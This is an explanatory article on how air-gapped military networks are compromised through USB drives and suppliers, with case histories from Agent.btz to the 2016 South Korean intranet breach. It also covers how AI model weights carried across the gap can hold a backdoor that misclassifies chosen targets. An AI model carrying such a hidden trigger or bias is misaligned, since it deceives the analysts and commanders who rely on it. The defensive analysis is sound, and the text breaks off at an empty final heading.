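# Supply-chain compromise of air-gapped military networks that run machine-learning systems

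## Isolated military networks and the parts of a learned system

Armed forces keep their most sensitive information on computer networks that are meant to be unreachable from the public internet. The strictest form of separation is an air gap, which physically isolates a network from the internet and from less trusted networks, so that data crosses only when someone or something carries it. An air gap stops remote attackers. It does much less against supply-chain compromise, which is tampering with a product, component or service before or while its user receives it, because the victim then carries the attack across the gap during ordinary work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes commercial AI models already in use on US classified systems, and a buyer cannot tell how such a model will behave just by inspecting its files.

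### Air gaps and separation by configuration

*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a reference work for internet engineers, defines an air gap as a separation in which two systems have no physical connection and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. In its example, two computers are on opposite sides of a room, and a person carries a disk from one to the other. If the computers hold material at different levels of secrecy, the transfer may also require reclassifying the disk's contents, so somebody has to decide whether to allow it.

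Many people use the term "air gap" more loosely. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024), a survey of attacks on such networks, counts logical as well as physical disconnection. In a logical separation, the same cables and routers may serve both sides, and settings such as firewall rules, access lists and encryption keep the traffic apart. Someone can undo a setting by mistake or from far away, whereas a true air gap fails only when somebody physically brings something across or plugs something in. The broader term "isolated network" covers any network that its owners mean to keep unreachable from outside, whether they separate it physically or only by configuration.

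The line between isolated and connected networks can be blurred, as it is in the US military. In 1983 the Department of Defense moved its unclassified traffic off the ARPANET, the research network that grew into the internet, and onto a separate network called MILNET. Gateways still relayed e-mail between the two. In the 1990s MILNET became NIPRNet, which carries sensitive but unclassified work for roughly four million users and connects to the public internet through a small number of monitored gateways. A second network, SIPRNet, carries information up to the secret level for around half a million people. A third, JWICS, carries top-secret intelligence for perhaps 200,000 users. People who work at several levels may have a separate computer for each on the same desk.

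The three networks are separate at the user's desk but have much in common underneath. In *Network Services*, the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), the Pentagon's network operator, lists all three as offerings of one worldwide network "partitioned by security demands". Much of the partition consists of encryption. A device at each site encrypts classified traffic before it enters the long-distance lines, and a matching device decrypts it at the other end, so secret data can travel over links that also carry less sensitive traffic. In *Secret IP*, its description of SIPRNet, DISA tells customers to supply their own encryption devices and advertises a gateway to secret-level information held by other federal agencies, the intelligence services and allies.

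"Most would not call SIPRNet an air-gapped network," US intelligence staff wrote in a classified page on threats to air-gapped networks in Intellipedia, their internal encyclopaedia. The page was last edited in July 2012 and later published by The Intercept (*Intellipedia*, 2019). Staff disagreed about whether the term ruled out every connection or only a connection to the internet. They wrote that people often connected SIPRNet machines to the internet by accident, and that ordinary viruses had turned up on classified military networks in 2003 and 2004, apparently through unauthorised links. Nobody had aimed those viruses at classified systems, so their presence suggests that separation by configuration offers limited protection. Staff thought that systems for generating cryptographic keys probably came closer to the strict definition, as did some tightly restricted networks, but that real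 air gaps were becoming rarer.

### Why data has to cross

Air gaps were becoming rarer because a military network needs software updates and soon stops being useful if it takes in nothing from outside. According to TechTarget's *air gapping*, an entry in a trade reference, administrators download each update on a connected machine, carry it over and install it by hand, and if they neglect this, the isolated machines stay open to flaws that everyone else has repaired. Refusing all deliveries is therefore also unsafe.

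Besides updates, an isolated network takes in data, hardware and tools made by people outside it. Much intelligence comes from less secret networks, including commercial satellite pictures, press reports and material from allies, and analysts want it beside their classified sources. Maps also need to be kept current. When hardware breaks, the replacement disk drive or network card comes with built-in software from the factory. A technician who comes to repair a server may bring a laptop full of diagnostic tools.

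Where traffic is heavy, armed forces use a cross-domain gateway instead of a person carrying a disk. The gateway is a controlled device that passes approved data between networks of different classification. The official term is *cross domain solution*, and the glossary entry from NIST, the US standards institute, covers manual or automatic transfer by one device or several. Some gateways let data flow in only one direction. Others, called guards, take each message apart and check its contents against a list of what may pass. An automatic guard violates Shirey's second condition, so a network behind one is isolated but, strictly speaking, no longer air-gapped.

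NSA's *National Cross Domain Strategy & Management Office* sets the security requirements for these devices and oversees a testing programme. A DoD (2015) instruction also requires a department-level decision on the risk of each such connection, in addition to the approval that the system itself needs before it operates. These precautions seem to have worked, at least up to 2012. According to the page that The Intercept published, the NSA's threat analysts knew of no case of an intruder breaking into a network through a gateway. A typical guard scanned incoming files for viruses and accepted only rigidly formatted messages, so an attacker had to smuggle malicious code through in fragments and assemble it on the far side.

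### What an attacker needs

An attacker needs a way into an air-gapped network, but only some attacks also need a way out. Guri divides attacks on these networks into three phases: getting in, collecting data and getting the data out. These phases describe espionage, where stolen data is useless until it reaches the attacker. A saboteur can skip the last two phases and do the damage inside the network.

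Security engineers describe what they are protecting with three properties:

- Confidentiality: only people with permission can read the information.
- Integrity: the information and the software are free from secret or unauthorised changes.
- Availability: the system works when its users need it.

Of these three, an air gap protects confidentiality the most, because an intruder who gets malicious code inside still has to get the secrets out. The analysts on the page from The Intercept noted that a machine with a tampered start-up chip still needs some path to the internet before it can leak anything. Guri, too, treats getting data out as the harder problem. Much of Guri's research consists of laboratory demonstrations that it can be done, for example by sending data to a smartphone a few metres away as sound too high for people to hear, though this requires a phone in the right place. People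 can also carry data out. In April 2006 the US press reported that cleaners at Bagram air base in Afghanistan had stolen memory sticks holding classified information and sold them at the local bazaar.

Integrity and availability have no such second line of defence. A change that corrupts a database or shuts down a server only has to cross the air gap once, inward, and needs no reply. The Intellipedia analysts did identify timing as a difficulty for the saboteur. Disabling a machine is easier than stealing from it, but if the failure is to coincide with a military operation, something has to trigger it at the right moment, and an attacker who cannot reach the network cannot send the signal. The attacker can build in a trigger condition beforehand, but must then guess what future circumstances will be.

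How does the first crossing happen? The analysts named three entry routes: direct physical attack, a trusted insider, and the supply chain.

In a physical attack, an outsider gets to the equipment. In a 2004 exercise, US Air Force personnel playing intruders used forged credentials to enter the opposing side's headquarters and installed a device that joined two physically separate networks, so that they could get back in later over the internet.

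The insider may be a spy or saboteur with authorised access, or may unknowingly introduce the compromise while doing ordinary work, like the authorised user whose thumb drive carried malicious software onto SIPRNet in 2008.

A supply-chain attack relies on the target's own purchasing to bring a compromised product into its network. An adversary might recruit a programmer at a supplier, set up a front company, or swap a genuine product for an altered one during shipping or routine maintenance. The analysts thought such tampering extremely hard to detect because modern hardware and software are so complicated. They also thought it hard to carry out, because subtle tampering takes rare skills and a lot of money, and the adversary must make sure that the altered item ends up in the chosen network.

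Guri also lists configuration errors, such as a badly set firewall, as a way in. On a network isolated only by its settings, this is a separate route that needs no accomplice. Across a true air gap, somebody has to make the mistaken connection by hand, so the error becomes a case of the unwitting insider.

The Intellipedia page rated the overall danger low, reasoning that the best attack would combine several routes, such as an insider who plants a device and a tampered gateway that later connects to it, and that each added step makes failure more likely. That holds for a multi-step attack aimed at remote control. It applies less to a single altered product that needs no further contact with its maker, and even less when the customer orders the product specifically for the isolated network, because the attacker then doesn't have to direct it there. A commercial AI model installed on a classified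 system is such a product.

### Training, weights and runtime

Most military software follows rules that programmers wrote. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data instead. Suppose an air force collects far more reconnaissance images than its analysts can look at, and wants a program to sort them into "military vehicles", "aircraft" and "nothing of interest". Nobody can write a rule that recognises a truck from above in every light, at every angle and under every kind of netting. So the developers train the program on, say, 100,000 images that analysts have already sorted.

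To a computer an image is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each dot: x1, x2, x3 and so on. The simplest possible model gives each pile a score by multiplying every brightness by a number of its own and adding up the results:

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + …

The image goes to the pile with the highest score. The numbers w1, w2, w3 are the weights, and each pile has its own set. At the start they are random and the sorting is useless. Training is the process that improves them. The training program shows the model an image, compares its answer with the analysts' answer and calculates the size of the error. It then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or slightly lower value would have made the error smaller, and moves the weight a small step that way:

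new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

The slope is the rate at which the error grows as that weight grows. After many passes through the 100,000 images, the errors become rare, and the developers stop training and freeze the weights. A practical image model stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple non-linear step between them, and has millions of weights. A large language model, the kind that answers questions in prose, can have hundreds of billions. These larger models work on the same principle, and their weights are still the numbers, set by training, that determine what the model does.

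To sort a new picture, a computer needs a model's weights and a runtime, the software that uses them to run the model. The runtime loads the file of weights into memory, reads the image, does the arithmetic and returns the name of a category. It is ordinary software written by programmers, and it can run many different models. For example, a runtime that sorts reconnaissance images can sort X-rays if it is given a different file of weights.

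When the air force installs the sorter on a secret network, the weights and the runtime cross the air gap. The 100,000 images usually stay behind, as do the computers that did the training and the people who decided what counted as a vehicle. An inspector who has the source code of a conventional program can, with patience, find the line that makes it ignore a certain kind of truck. If the sorter ignores that truck, the reason is spread over millions of numbers, none of which means anything by itself. A guard at a gateway has the same difficulty. It can confirm that the file is a well-formed list of numbers, but that check doesn't show how the sorter will respond to a picture.

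The three properties apply to the sorter as they do to any other system. Its confidentiality fails if the secret pictures leak, and its availability fails if the program will not start. The learned part adds a way for its integrity to fail. Someone who altered the training images, or the weights afterwards, could make the sorter put pictures of one type of missile launcher in "nothing of interest". If it does so only under a condition the attacker chose, specialists call this a backdoor. The attack needs no connection out of the isolated network, because the harm happens inside it when analysts miss the launchers by never opening that pile.

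The usual case for putting AI on isolated networks is mainly about preventing queries from leaking. *Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre, warns that a company offering a language model over the internet sees everything its customers ask. It recommends air-gapped AI for national defence, which does prevent this leak because a model with no connection to its maker cannot send queries back. But its list of dangers also includes hidden biases that could sway reports or leaders' decisions. If such a bias is in the model's weights, it enters the isolated network with them, and disconnecting the network afterwards does not remove it. This leaves open which protections an air gap still provides when the model inside it was trained elsewhere.

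## Removable drives and the people who carry data across the gap

In nearly every publicly documented attack on an air-gapped network, malicious code crossed the gap on a USB drive. The person carrying the drive was usually doing a routine task, such as transferring a map, a report or a software update. Now that armed forces install AI models on classified systems, the task may also be transferring a file of model weights.

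### How malware crosses on a drive

Suppose an embassy keeps confidential files on an isolated computer and uses another computer for e-mail. A clerk moves documents between the two on a USB drive. An attacker abroad cannot reach the isolated computer, so the attack starts with the other one:

1. The clerk opens an infected e-mail attachment, which installs malicious software (malware) on the e-mail computer.
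2. The malware waits until the clerk plugs in the drive, then copies itself onto it.
3. The clerk carries the drive to the isolated computer and plugs it in, and the malware starts running there.
4. The malware searches for documents and copies them to a hidden place on the drive.
5. The clerk takes the drive back to the e-mail computer, where the malware finds the documents and sends them to the attacker over the internet.

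The clerk is the only link between the two machines, so the speed of the theft depends on how often the clerk carries the drive between them. If the clerk visits the isolated computer once a week, an attacker who wants a different file may wait a week for the command to reach that computer, and must then wait for the drive to return with the file.

Getting the malware to run in step 3 is the difficult part. *Jumping the Air Gap*, a 2021 study by the Slovak security company ESET, describes three ways attackers have done this. Some exploited a flaw in Windows that ran their code without any action by the user. Others tricked the user into opening something that looked harmless, such as a decoy document or an altered installer. In the remaining cases, someone with physical access to the isolated computer ran the malware deliberately. In the decade before the study, Microsoft fixed more than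 ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files, but someone has to install such fixes on isolated computers by hand.

ESET uses "framework" for a set of malware components that work together across an air gap, and divides frameworks into connected and offline ones. The embassy example is a connected framework because it depends on an infected computer with internet access, which lets the attacker run the operation remotely. An offline framework uses no internet-connected computer. The evidence from such tools suggests that an operator or collaborator on site prepares the drive, runs the malware on the isolated computer and collects the stolen files. Offline frameworks are rarer. They leave nothing on a connected computer for a security product to find, but someone has to risk being caught with the drive.

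In about half of the frameworks, data can only travel outward. The component on the isolated computer steals what it was programmed to steal, and its developers cannot change its instructions once it is inside. The other half can also receive commands by drive, though mostly from a short list, such as copying files whose names match a pattern or running a particular program stored on the drive.

### Seventeen frameworks in fifteen years

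ESET tried to compare every malware framework then known to target air-gapped networks, using published work by more than ten organisations and some analysis of its own. It counted 17 over 15 years, four of which came to light in the first half of 2020. To qualify, malware had to have "an offline, covert communication mechanism between an air-gapped system and the attacker", which could run in both directions or only outward.

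All 17 frameworks attacked Windows computers, were used for spying, and moved data across the air gap on USB drives. The USB finding is strong evidence because the selection rule would also have included malware that communicated by any other hidden means.

The finding about espionage is weaker because the definition excludes a program that crosses inward, does its damage and never reports back, which is the simplest kind of sabotage. ESET does mention sabotage in at least one case, and *Jumping the air gap*, Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz's conference presentation of the same research, includes the sabotage worm Stuxnet among its examples. But the study can't be used to estimate how common sabotage is, and its definition would also exclude a tampered AI model that only gave wrong answers inside the network.

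The finding about Windows has a similar problem. The servers that run large AI models mostly use Linux, and ESET found no framework built for it. That could mean attackers had no interest in such machines, or that nobody had looked hard at them.

The study's biggest limitation is that it covers only discovered tools. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and isolated computers send none. ESET calls this a significant blind spot, and several of the frameworks had been active for many years before anyone exposed them. Three of the 17 are known only from the Vault 7 leaks, a collection of CIA documents that WikiLeaks published in 2017. The documents describe tools in operation between 2013 and 2016, but ESET never found a copy of any of them in use. The blind spot probably also skews the count towards connected frameworks,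 since half of a connected framework is on a computer where security products can detect it.

The selection rule would also have admitted malware that leaks data by sound, light or radio, but ESET found none. Laboratories have shown many times that such leaks are possible, as in Guri's work on inaudible sound. In October 2026, *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs* (Ahmed, 2026) described another demonstration, in which researchers leaked data by controlling the power at a computer's USB ports, for example by changing how a phone charges. Researchers ran these demonstrations on their own equipment. ESET knew of alleged sightings in real attacks, but of no publicly analysed case that had passed peer review. SPECTER also requires a computer that the attacker has already compromised, so it can carry data out of an isolated network but can't be used to break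 into one. ESET advises defenders to deal with USB drives first, which seems right on this evidence.

### Agent.btz in US military networks

The best-known crossing into military networks happened in 2008. Nakashima (2011) reconstructed it in a Washington Post article, *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, from interviews with about two dozen officials and others who knew of the operation. A worm, malware that copies itself between computers, had circulated on the internet for months without causing alarm. In June 2008 it turned up on a NATO government's military computers, and the Finnish security company F-Secure named it Agent.btz.

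That October, an NSA analyst noticed a signal from inside SIPRNet, the US military's secret-level network. A program called Agent.btz was trying to contact an outside computer for instructions, a behaviour called beaconing. It was also on JWICS, the top-secret network. Agent.btz copied itself onto every thumb drive used on an infected machine, and the drive could then infect the next machine.

NSA officials told their director on the afternoon of 24 October and briefed the military leadership and senior members of Congress that evening. The analysts worked through the night on a way to answer the worm's beacon with an order to shut down. The next day they drove a server to a nearby DISA office and tested the method there. The worm on the test server went dormant.

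Cleaning the real networks was much slower, because technicians had to take infected computers offline one at a time and reformat their disks. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that the work took nearly 14 months. The general in charge of US Strategic Command, which had a leading role in defending the networks, asked how many computers the military had on the networks and still had no answer after more than a month. In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives. Officers in the field objected, many of whom relied on the drives to download combat imagery and share after-action reports. The Pentagon partly lifted the ban in February 2010.

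William Lynn, then deputy secretary of defense, made the official account public in *Defending a New Domain* (2010). He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on a flash drive, that the drive was inserted into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and that the code then spread through a network run by US Central Command, which was fighting the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever and said it created a "digital beachhead" from which data could flow to servers under foreign control.

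Some of those who had cleaned up the worm doubted that a foreign intelligence service was behind it. Officers told Shachtman that Russian hackers had used the code before, but that months of forensic work never made clear who was responsible for this infection. Agent.btz was a variant of a three-year-old worm that the security company Symantec had rated "Very Low" risk in 2007. Defenders could stop its spread by banning drives or by switching off the Windows feature that starts programs on a drive automatically. When Shachtman asked Lynn why an intelligence service would attack the Pentagon with something so weak, Lynn said that the worm was "tied to a foreign intelligence service" and declined to discuss the forensics. He agreed that it was not the most capable threat, and argued that a compromise by so weak a tool showed how badly the Pentagon needed a new strategy.

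Nakashima reports from interviews that investigators collected thousands of thumb drives, many of them infected, but never identified the one that started the infection. This is hard to reconcile with Lynn's specific story about the first drive, unless Lynn had evidence that the investigators lacked. Most infections were in Afghanistan, and one former official was fairly confident that somebody had used a drive at a public computer, such as one in an internet café, and then plugged it into a classified machine. Antipov's much later retelling, *Четырнадцать месяцев позора Пентагона после похода за флешками в соседний ларек* (2026), connects the episode to flash drives from a nearby stall.

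Who wrote the worm is a separate question from whether anyone aimed it at the US military. Former officials told Nakashima there was evidence of a Russian role in developing it, which Russia denied. Some of the officials doubted that the Russian spy service had built the worm to get into US military computers, and suggested that organised criminals might have made it to steal any records worth selling. Others had no doubt that the Pentagon was the target. The code is poor evidence of authorship. In a 2011 Reuters report carried by Dawn, the security consultant Jeffrey Carr said a sample of Agent.btz showed signs of Chinese origin, but added that a Russian operator would have had good reason to use Chinese code.

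The doubters' version is more worrying for anyone who relies on an isolated network. If they are right, people doing their jobs carried a crude worm into the Pentagon's top-secret network on their drives, even though nobody had aimed it at the Pentagon. That would be consistent with the ordinary viruses that turned up on classified networks in 2003 and 2004.

Isolation did help keep classified data inside the networks. Officials found no evidence that Agent.btz ever reached its controllers or delivered any documents to them, and Shachtman points out that the two classified networks had only minimal connections to the internet. The worm's attempt to contact its controllers also exposed it, because it produced the beacon that the NSA analyst noticed.

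### Stuxnet and sabotage without a return trip

According to Dark Reading's *USB Devices the Common Denominator in All Attacks on Air-Gapped Systems*, the Stuxnet worm, which became public in 2010, crippled a uranium enrichment facility and, like the other attacks on air-gapped systems, involved a USB stick. The facility, at Natanz in Iran, used centrifuges that spin uranium gas at very high speed to separate its isotopes. The computers that controlled the centrifuges had no connection to the internet, and Stuxnet did not need instructions from outside to do its damage.

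It is still uncertain who carried the worm in, but contractors are the most likely candidates. Researchers traced the earliest known infections to Iranian industrial companies of the kind that supply and service such plants. An engineer from one of these companies could have unknowingly brought it in on a drive or laptop during routine work. The attackers would then have had a carrier on site, as in the offline frameworks ESET described, without having to recruit one.

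Stuxnet could spread to many Windows computers without harming the machinery attached to them. It checked for a particular arrangement of industrial controllers, the small computers that run machinery. Where it found that arrangement, it damaged the centrifuges by changing their speed. It also showed the operators readings it had recorded during normal running, so they had little reason to suspect the control system.

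Stuxnet's makers could not count on sending a signal to start the damage, so they designed the worm to start it when it found the target equipment. On computers with internet access, the worm did try to contact its makers' servers, but it already carried the instructions for the sabotage and did not need a reply. The attackers therefore had to know in detail how the plant was built before they released the worm.

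The false readings are at least as important as the crossing of the air gap. An air gap does not make a display accurate, and staff at an isolated plant who see normal numbers will carry on as usual. They could have discovered the deception only by checking the centrifuges without relying on the compromised controllers.

### Campaigns since 2019

Government spies have continued to use the same route. In October 2024 ESET described two sets of tools that it attributes to GoldenJackal, an espionage group that targets governments and diplomats. ESET detected the first at a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019, and the second repeatedly between May 2022 and March 2024 at a government organisation in an EU country.

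At the embassy, a drive had to cross the gap three times before the attackers could run programs of their choice on an isolated computer. On the first crossing it carried in the malware, probably disguised as a folder so that a user would click on it. On the second it brought out a description of the isolated computer, including its users and installed programs, which a connected computer forwarded to the attackers. They could then send programs suited to that computer, which the drive carried in on the third crossing. The malware already running there could start these programs without a click. The malware marked the drives it found and used only those that had been in both a connected and an isolated computer.

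Part of this sequence is reconstructed. ESET never saw the component that first infected the drives, and inferred it from a similar tool the group used in later attacks. It also never saw the component that must have copied documents from the isolated computer onto the drives, and could not establish how the attackers got into the embassy's connected computer. The main spying tools it did see in action were running on computers with internet access, as one would expect given the blind spot ESET had described three years earlier.

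In the second campaign, GoldenJackal split the work among the victim's computers. Some collected files from USB drives, others distributed files and settings across the local network, and others sent the stolen files out through Outlook e-mail accounts or Google Drive. One program discarded stolen messages from a long list of senders, many of them newsletters and press offices, and ESET concluded that the group must have been active for some time to compile such a list. ESET counts this as a second toolset for breaching air-gapped systems, but notes that the tool that spread malware by USB drive was not built specifically for that purpose, though it could serve it. The embassy is therefore the firmer case of an air-gap breach. ESET does not attribute the group to any state, though a phrase in the code is weak evidence that the developers spoke Russian.

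*APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes Ruby Jumper, a campaign that researchers at the security company Zscaler discovered in December 2025 and attribute with high confidence to APT37, a group backed by North Korea. One of its tools infects removable drives by hiding the owner's files and leaving lookalikes in their place, so that a person who tries to open a familiar document starts the malware. A second tool reads commands for a particular computer from the drive and saves the results there for collection on the connected side. Other tools record keystrokes, sound and video.

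Park's evidence comes from taking the tools apart and shows what they can do, but the report names no isolated network that they entered. The only clue to the intended victims is a decoy document, an Arabic translation of a North Korean newspaper article about the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In the malware that Park examined, the file meant to hold the code for infecting the next computer was empty. Park thinks the operators fill it in later, by hand or by sending a command. Ruby Jumper is therefore good evidence that a state-backed group is investing in this method, but it is not a confirmed breach like the one in 2008.

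Japan's army, the Ground Self-Defense Force, suffered an infection on a closed network. Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026) relays a report by the newspaper Nikkei, which had seen internal army documents. The army received eight USB drives in March 2024, during earthquake relief work, and used infected ones on the closed network for nearly a year. In February 2025 a soldier at Itami, near Osaka, complained that a computer was slow. A scan found malware previously linked to a Chinese hacker group, and investigators found it on six of the eight drives. More than 50 computers had been connected to the infected drives, and nearly half of those handled classified data such as unit movements.

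Army rules required personnel to scan outside drives on receipt and again during use, and according to Nikkei, the infection got through despite those rules. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the army had found that nobody checked the drives for viruses before using them. A member of the force had brought them in outside official procurement. The army could not find out where they had come from, and it remains unclear whether someone tampered with them before they were sold or they later picked up the malware from an infected computer.

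## Tampered software and hardware from suppliers

The infected drives in Japan had bypassed official procurement, but products that the buyer approved through procurement can also carry malicious code. Security rules may forbid soldiers from plugging in stray drives, but they require administrators to install the latest antivirus updates, which could contain such code.

### Why attackers go through suppliers

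Antivirus software is a good example of what an attacker can gain through a supplier. It must be able to read and delete every file on a computer, so it has more power than almost any other program installed there. Organisations usually install the same product on all their machines. It also needs constant updates, and on a large network a relay server collects these from the supplier and distributes them to the other computers. Whoever controls that server can run a program on thousands of machines at once.

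The hardest part of attacking an isolated network is getting malicious code onto it, and the defender does this for the attacker by carrying in a supplier's tampered update. The supplier is an ordinary company with office computers on the internet, and is probably easier to break into than the army it serves.

Computers check where an update came from. The supplier signs each update with a secret key, and a certificate ties that key to the supplier's name. But the signature only proves that someone with the key signed the file. If an intruder has copied the key, or altered the update before the supplier signed it, the malicious file passes the check.

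An attacker who first finds out which companies already supply the target also has little trouble getting an altered product into the right network. The Intellipedia analysts had considered reaching the right network a difficulty.

### The breach of South Korea's military intranet

South Korea's armed forces use an internal "defence network" for military work and a separate external network for the internet. A spokesman quoted in The Korea Times (2008) said that staff could not store military data, or even use word processors, on computers with web access. Gamel (2016) reported in Stars and Stripes that the internal network had been breached, although the military had previously said it was safe because it was separate from the internet.

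The attack began at the company that supplied the forces' antivirus software, which hackers penetrated in 2015. According to Choi, in *Government Loses Lawsuit Against Domestic Companies*, military prosecutors concluded that the hackers collected certificates and the source code of the antivirus program and analysed them. Source code is the text that programmers write, and an intruder who has it can look for weaknesses in the way the program accepts updates. The hackers then broke into the relay server that handled antivirus updates on the defence ministry's internet side. (Koreans call antivirus software a "vaccine", so English-language reports often mention a "vaccine routing server".)

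A compromised server on the internet side endangered the internal network as well, because the two networks were connected at the Defense Integrated Data Center, which runs the information systems of the army, navy and air force. *A Case Study of the 2016 Korean Cyber Command Compromise* (Park, Park and James, 2017) traces the link to the private company that built the centre's computer network. The company connected the internal system to the external one during the work and did not disconnect them when it finished. Rhee Cheol-hee, a lawmaker on parliament's defence committee, told The Wall Street Journal that "they should have removed the connector jack immediately after maintenance work," as relayed by Business Insider. The accounts differ on whether the work was construction or maintenance, but both describe a temporary connection that was left in place afterwards.

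Malicious code first entered the military network by this route on 4 August 2016. It spread to about 3,200 computers, including the defence minister's work computer. Of these, 2,500 were on the external network and 700 on the internal one. On 23 September, 50 days after the code first entered, Cyber Command, the unit that counters attacks on the military's networks, detected signs of infection on its own antivirus relay server. The army took the relay servers off the network two days later, and a joint investigation team started work on 2 October.

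The supplier's antivirus system gave the attackers a trusted position from which to reach many computers. The network builder's forgotten link gave them a way into the internal network and a way out, which Agent.btz seems never to have found in 2008. Without the link, a tampered update carried across by hand might still have done damage, but it is hard to see how the attackers could have retrieved a large archive of documents.

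### How the official account changed

The breach became public on 1 October 2016, when Kim Jin-pyo, an opposition lawmaker on the defence committee, told the Yonhap news agency that someone had attacked Cyber Command's relay server. Paganini (2016) writes in *South Korea's military cyber command was hacked last month* that Kim thought it unlikely that the attackers had taken anything sensitive from the intranet, because the server was not directly connected to it. According to Gamel, military officials also played down the early reports.

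Two months later the ministry confirmed the intrusion. At a briefing on 6 December, quoted by Business Standard, its spokesman, Moon Sang-gyun, said that "malicious codes had spread to some computers in the intranet system" and that confidential information had leaked. The next day the ministry said that the intruders had come in through a server at the main data centre. According to the Arab Times, military investigators added that nobody had stolen the information on that server. On 12 December the defence minister said that the leaked material was not serious. On 13 December military prosecutors and the Defense Security Command, the military's counter-intelligence service, carried out a search and seizure.

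The biggest revision came in October 2017, when Rhee said the hackers had taken about 235 gigabytes of data, including details of Operational Plan 5015, the joint South Korean and US plan for a war with North Korea (Washington Times, 2017). The ministry had identified only about a fifth of the stolen material. That fifth included 295 classified documents: 226 marked secret, 42 confidential and 27 for official use only. According to *North Korea Hacked Seoul's War Plans*, an AFP report published by SecurityWeek, the hackers also took a contingency plan for South Korea's special forces, details of annual exercises with the United States, and information on important military sites and power plants.

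These figures depend on one lawmaker's account of what the ministry had found. A ministry spokesman and the Pentagon both declined to confirm it. But the account is fairly credible, because Rhee sat on the committee that oversees the ministry and gave an exact breakdown by classification. The 295 documents are a minimum, since a year after the theft the ministry had not identified most of the data.

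The attacker's identity is less certain. The military blamed North Korea because the attackers used internet addresses in Shenyang, China, that investigators had previously linked to North Korean hackers, the code resembled code from earlier attacks, and someone had used a Korean-language keyboard when building it. North Korea denied involvement and asked why its hackers would keep using the same addresses. Park and colleagues think this evidence is weak because descriptions of the supposed North Korean traces are public, so another attacker could imitate them, and because investigators attribute new attacks partly by their similarity to older ones whose attribution was never proved.

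The United States was more confident, and in September 2019 its Treasury sanctioned three North Korean hacking groups. One of them, Andariel, had allegedly targeted South Korea's defence ministry (O'Kane, 2019, *OFAC sanctions 3 North Korean state-sponsored cyber groups*). The Treasury's announcement listed the September 2016 intrusion into the minister's computer and the ministry's intranet among Andariel's operations, but the Treasury did not publish the evidence. North Korea is still the most likely culprit, though the public evidence is weaker than the official statements suggest.

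In October 2017 the government sued the network contractor and the antivirus company for 5 billion won, then roughly 4.4 million US dollars. It argued that they had failed to keep the two networks apart and had not reported the hack of the antivirus company even after the police told them about it. The Seoul Central District Court ruled against the government in August 2020, though that ruling doesn't disprove the prosecutors' account of how the attackers got in.

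The police warning may be the most useful detail in the case, if the government's claim about it is right. The attackers were inside the supplier long before they entered the military network, and someone outside the military knew. A customer who learns of a breach at a supplier can stop installing its updates until the supplier has checked them. Otherwise the customer will keep installing them, and diligent administrators will install them sooner.

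### Equipment altered on the way to the buyer

Intelligence services have also tampered with hardware, or tried to. The Intellipedia page published by The Intercept lists several cases:

- France's foreign intelligence service delivered computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services from 2002, and by 2004 could read everything that they processed.
- Germany's foreign intelligence service had set up a few front companies by October 2005, which it intended to use to get into the supply chain for computer components.
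- In 2000 the Iraqi regime executed or jailed a number of people connected with compromised computers meant for government use, and blamed Israeli intelligence.

The evidence for the German case came from an official exchange between intelligence services, whereas the evidence for the Senegal case came from a source with only indirect access to the facts.

The same page states that the United States tried to put implants in printers to disable Iraq's command network during the 1991 Gulf War. This story is probably untrue, because it closely matches a 1991 April Fools' column in the magazine InfoWorld that parts of the American press later repeated as fact. The paragraph is marked unclassified, so its writer may have taken the story from newspapers.

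The best-documented method is to intercept equipment in transit. In 2014 the journalist Glenn Greenwald published an internal NSA document from 2010, leaked by Edward Snowden, describing the method. NSA staff and their partners diverted shipments of routers, servers and other network devices bound for foreign targets, took them to a secret location, installed implants, repacked them and sent them on. They could do this without the manufacturer or the customer knowing.

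The NSA designed those implants to make contact once the customer switched the equipment on, so on an isolated network they would need another way out. The Intellipedia staff pointed to the KVM switch as a possible route. This box connects one keyboard, screen and mouse to several computers, and many people who work at several levels of secrecy use one. Because it is electrically connected to both the classified and the unclassified machine, an altered switch might copy what someone types on one to the other. The staff thought such a switch could do a lot of damage but probably wouldn't give an attacker unrestricted access to an air-gapped network.

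Hardware implants are also difficult to remove. A computer's start-up chip and many of its expansion cards contain firmware, which is software stored in the device itself. Technicians cleaned up after Agent.btz by reformatting disks, but malicious firmware survives that because it isn't on the disk. Some implants in start-up chips can survive an attempt to rewrite the chip and make inspectors think the rewrite worked.

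### Counterfeits

Customers can also receive hardware that counterfeiters have altered for profit. In the largest known American case, Onur Aksoy ran a network of companies and online shops that sold counterfeit Cisco network equipment from China and Hong Kong. Many of the devices were old, used or cheaper models that counterfeiters had modified to look like new and more expensive ones, with pirated software added. Aksoy sold tens of thousands of devices, and in May 2024 a US court sentenced him to six and a half years in prison. According to the Justice Department, some of the devices ended up in sensitive military systems, including platforms that support F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters and the B-52 bomber.

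Prosecutors treated this as fraud, and there is no public evidence that anyone had put spying tools in the devices. They were dangerous mainly because they broke down. But the case shows that network hardware with unauthorised internal changes, and software of unknown origin, could get through military purchasing for years. The checks that missed a fake made for profit might well miss one made by an intelligence service, which would presumably take more care. The Intellipedia staff had written much earlier that the US government had bought fraudulent computer equipment that "luckily" was not a foreign intelligence attack.

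### Secure drives that were not secure

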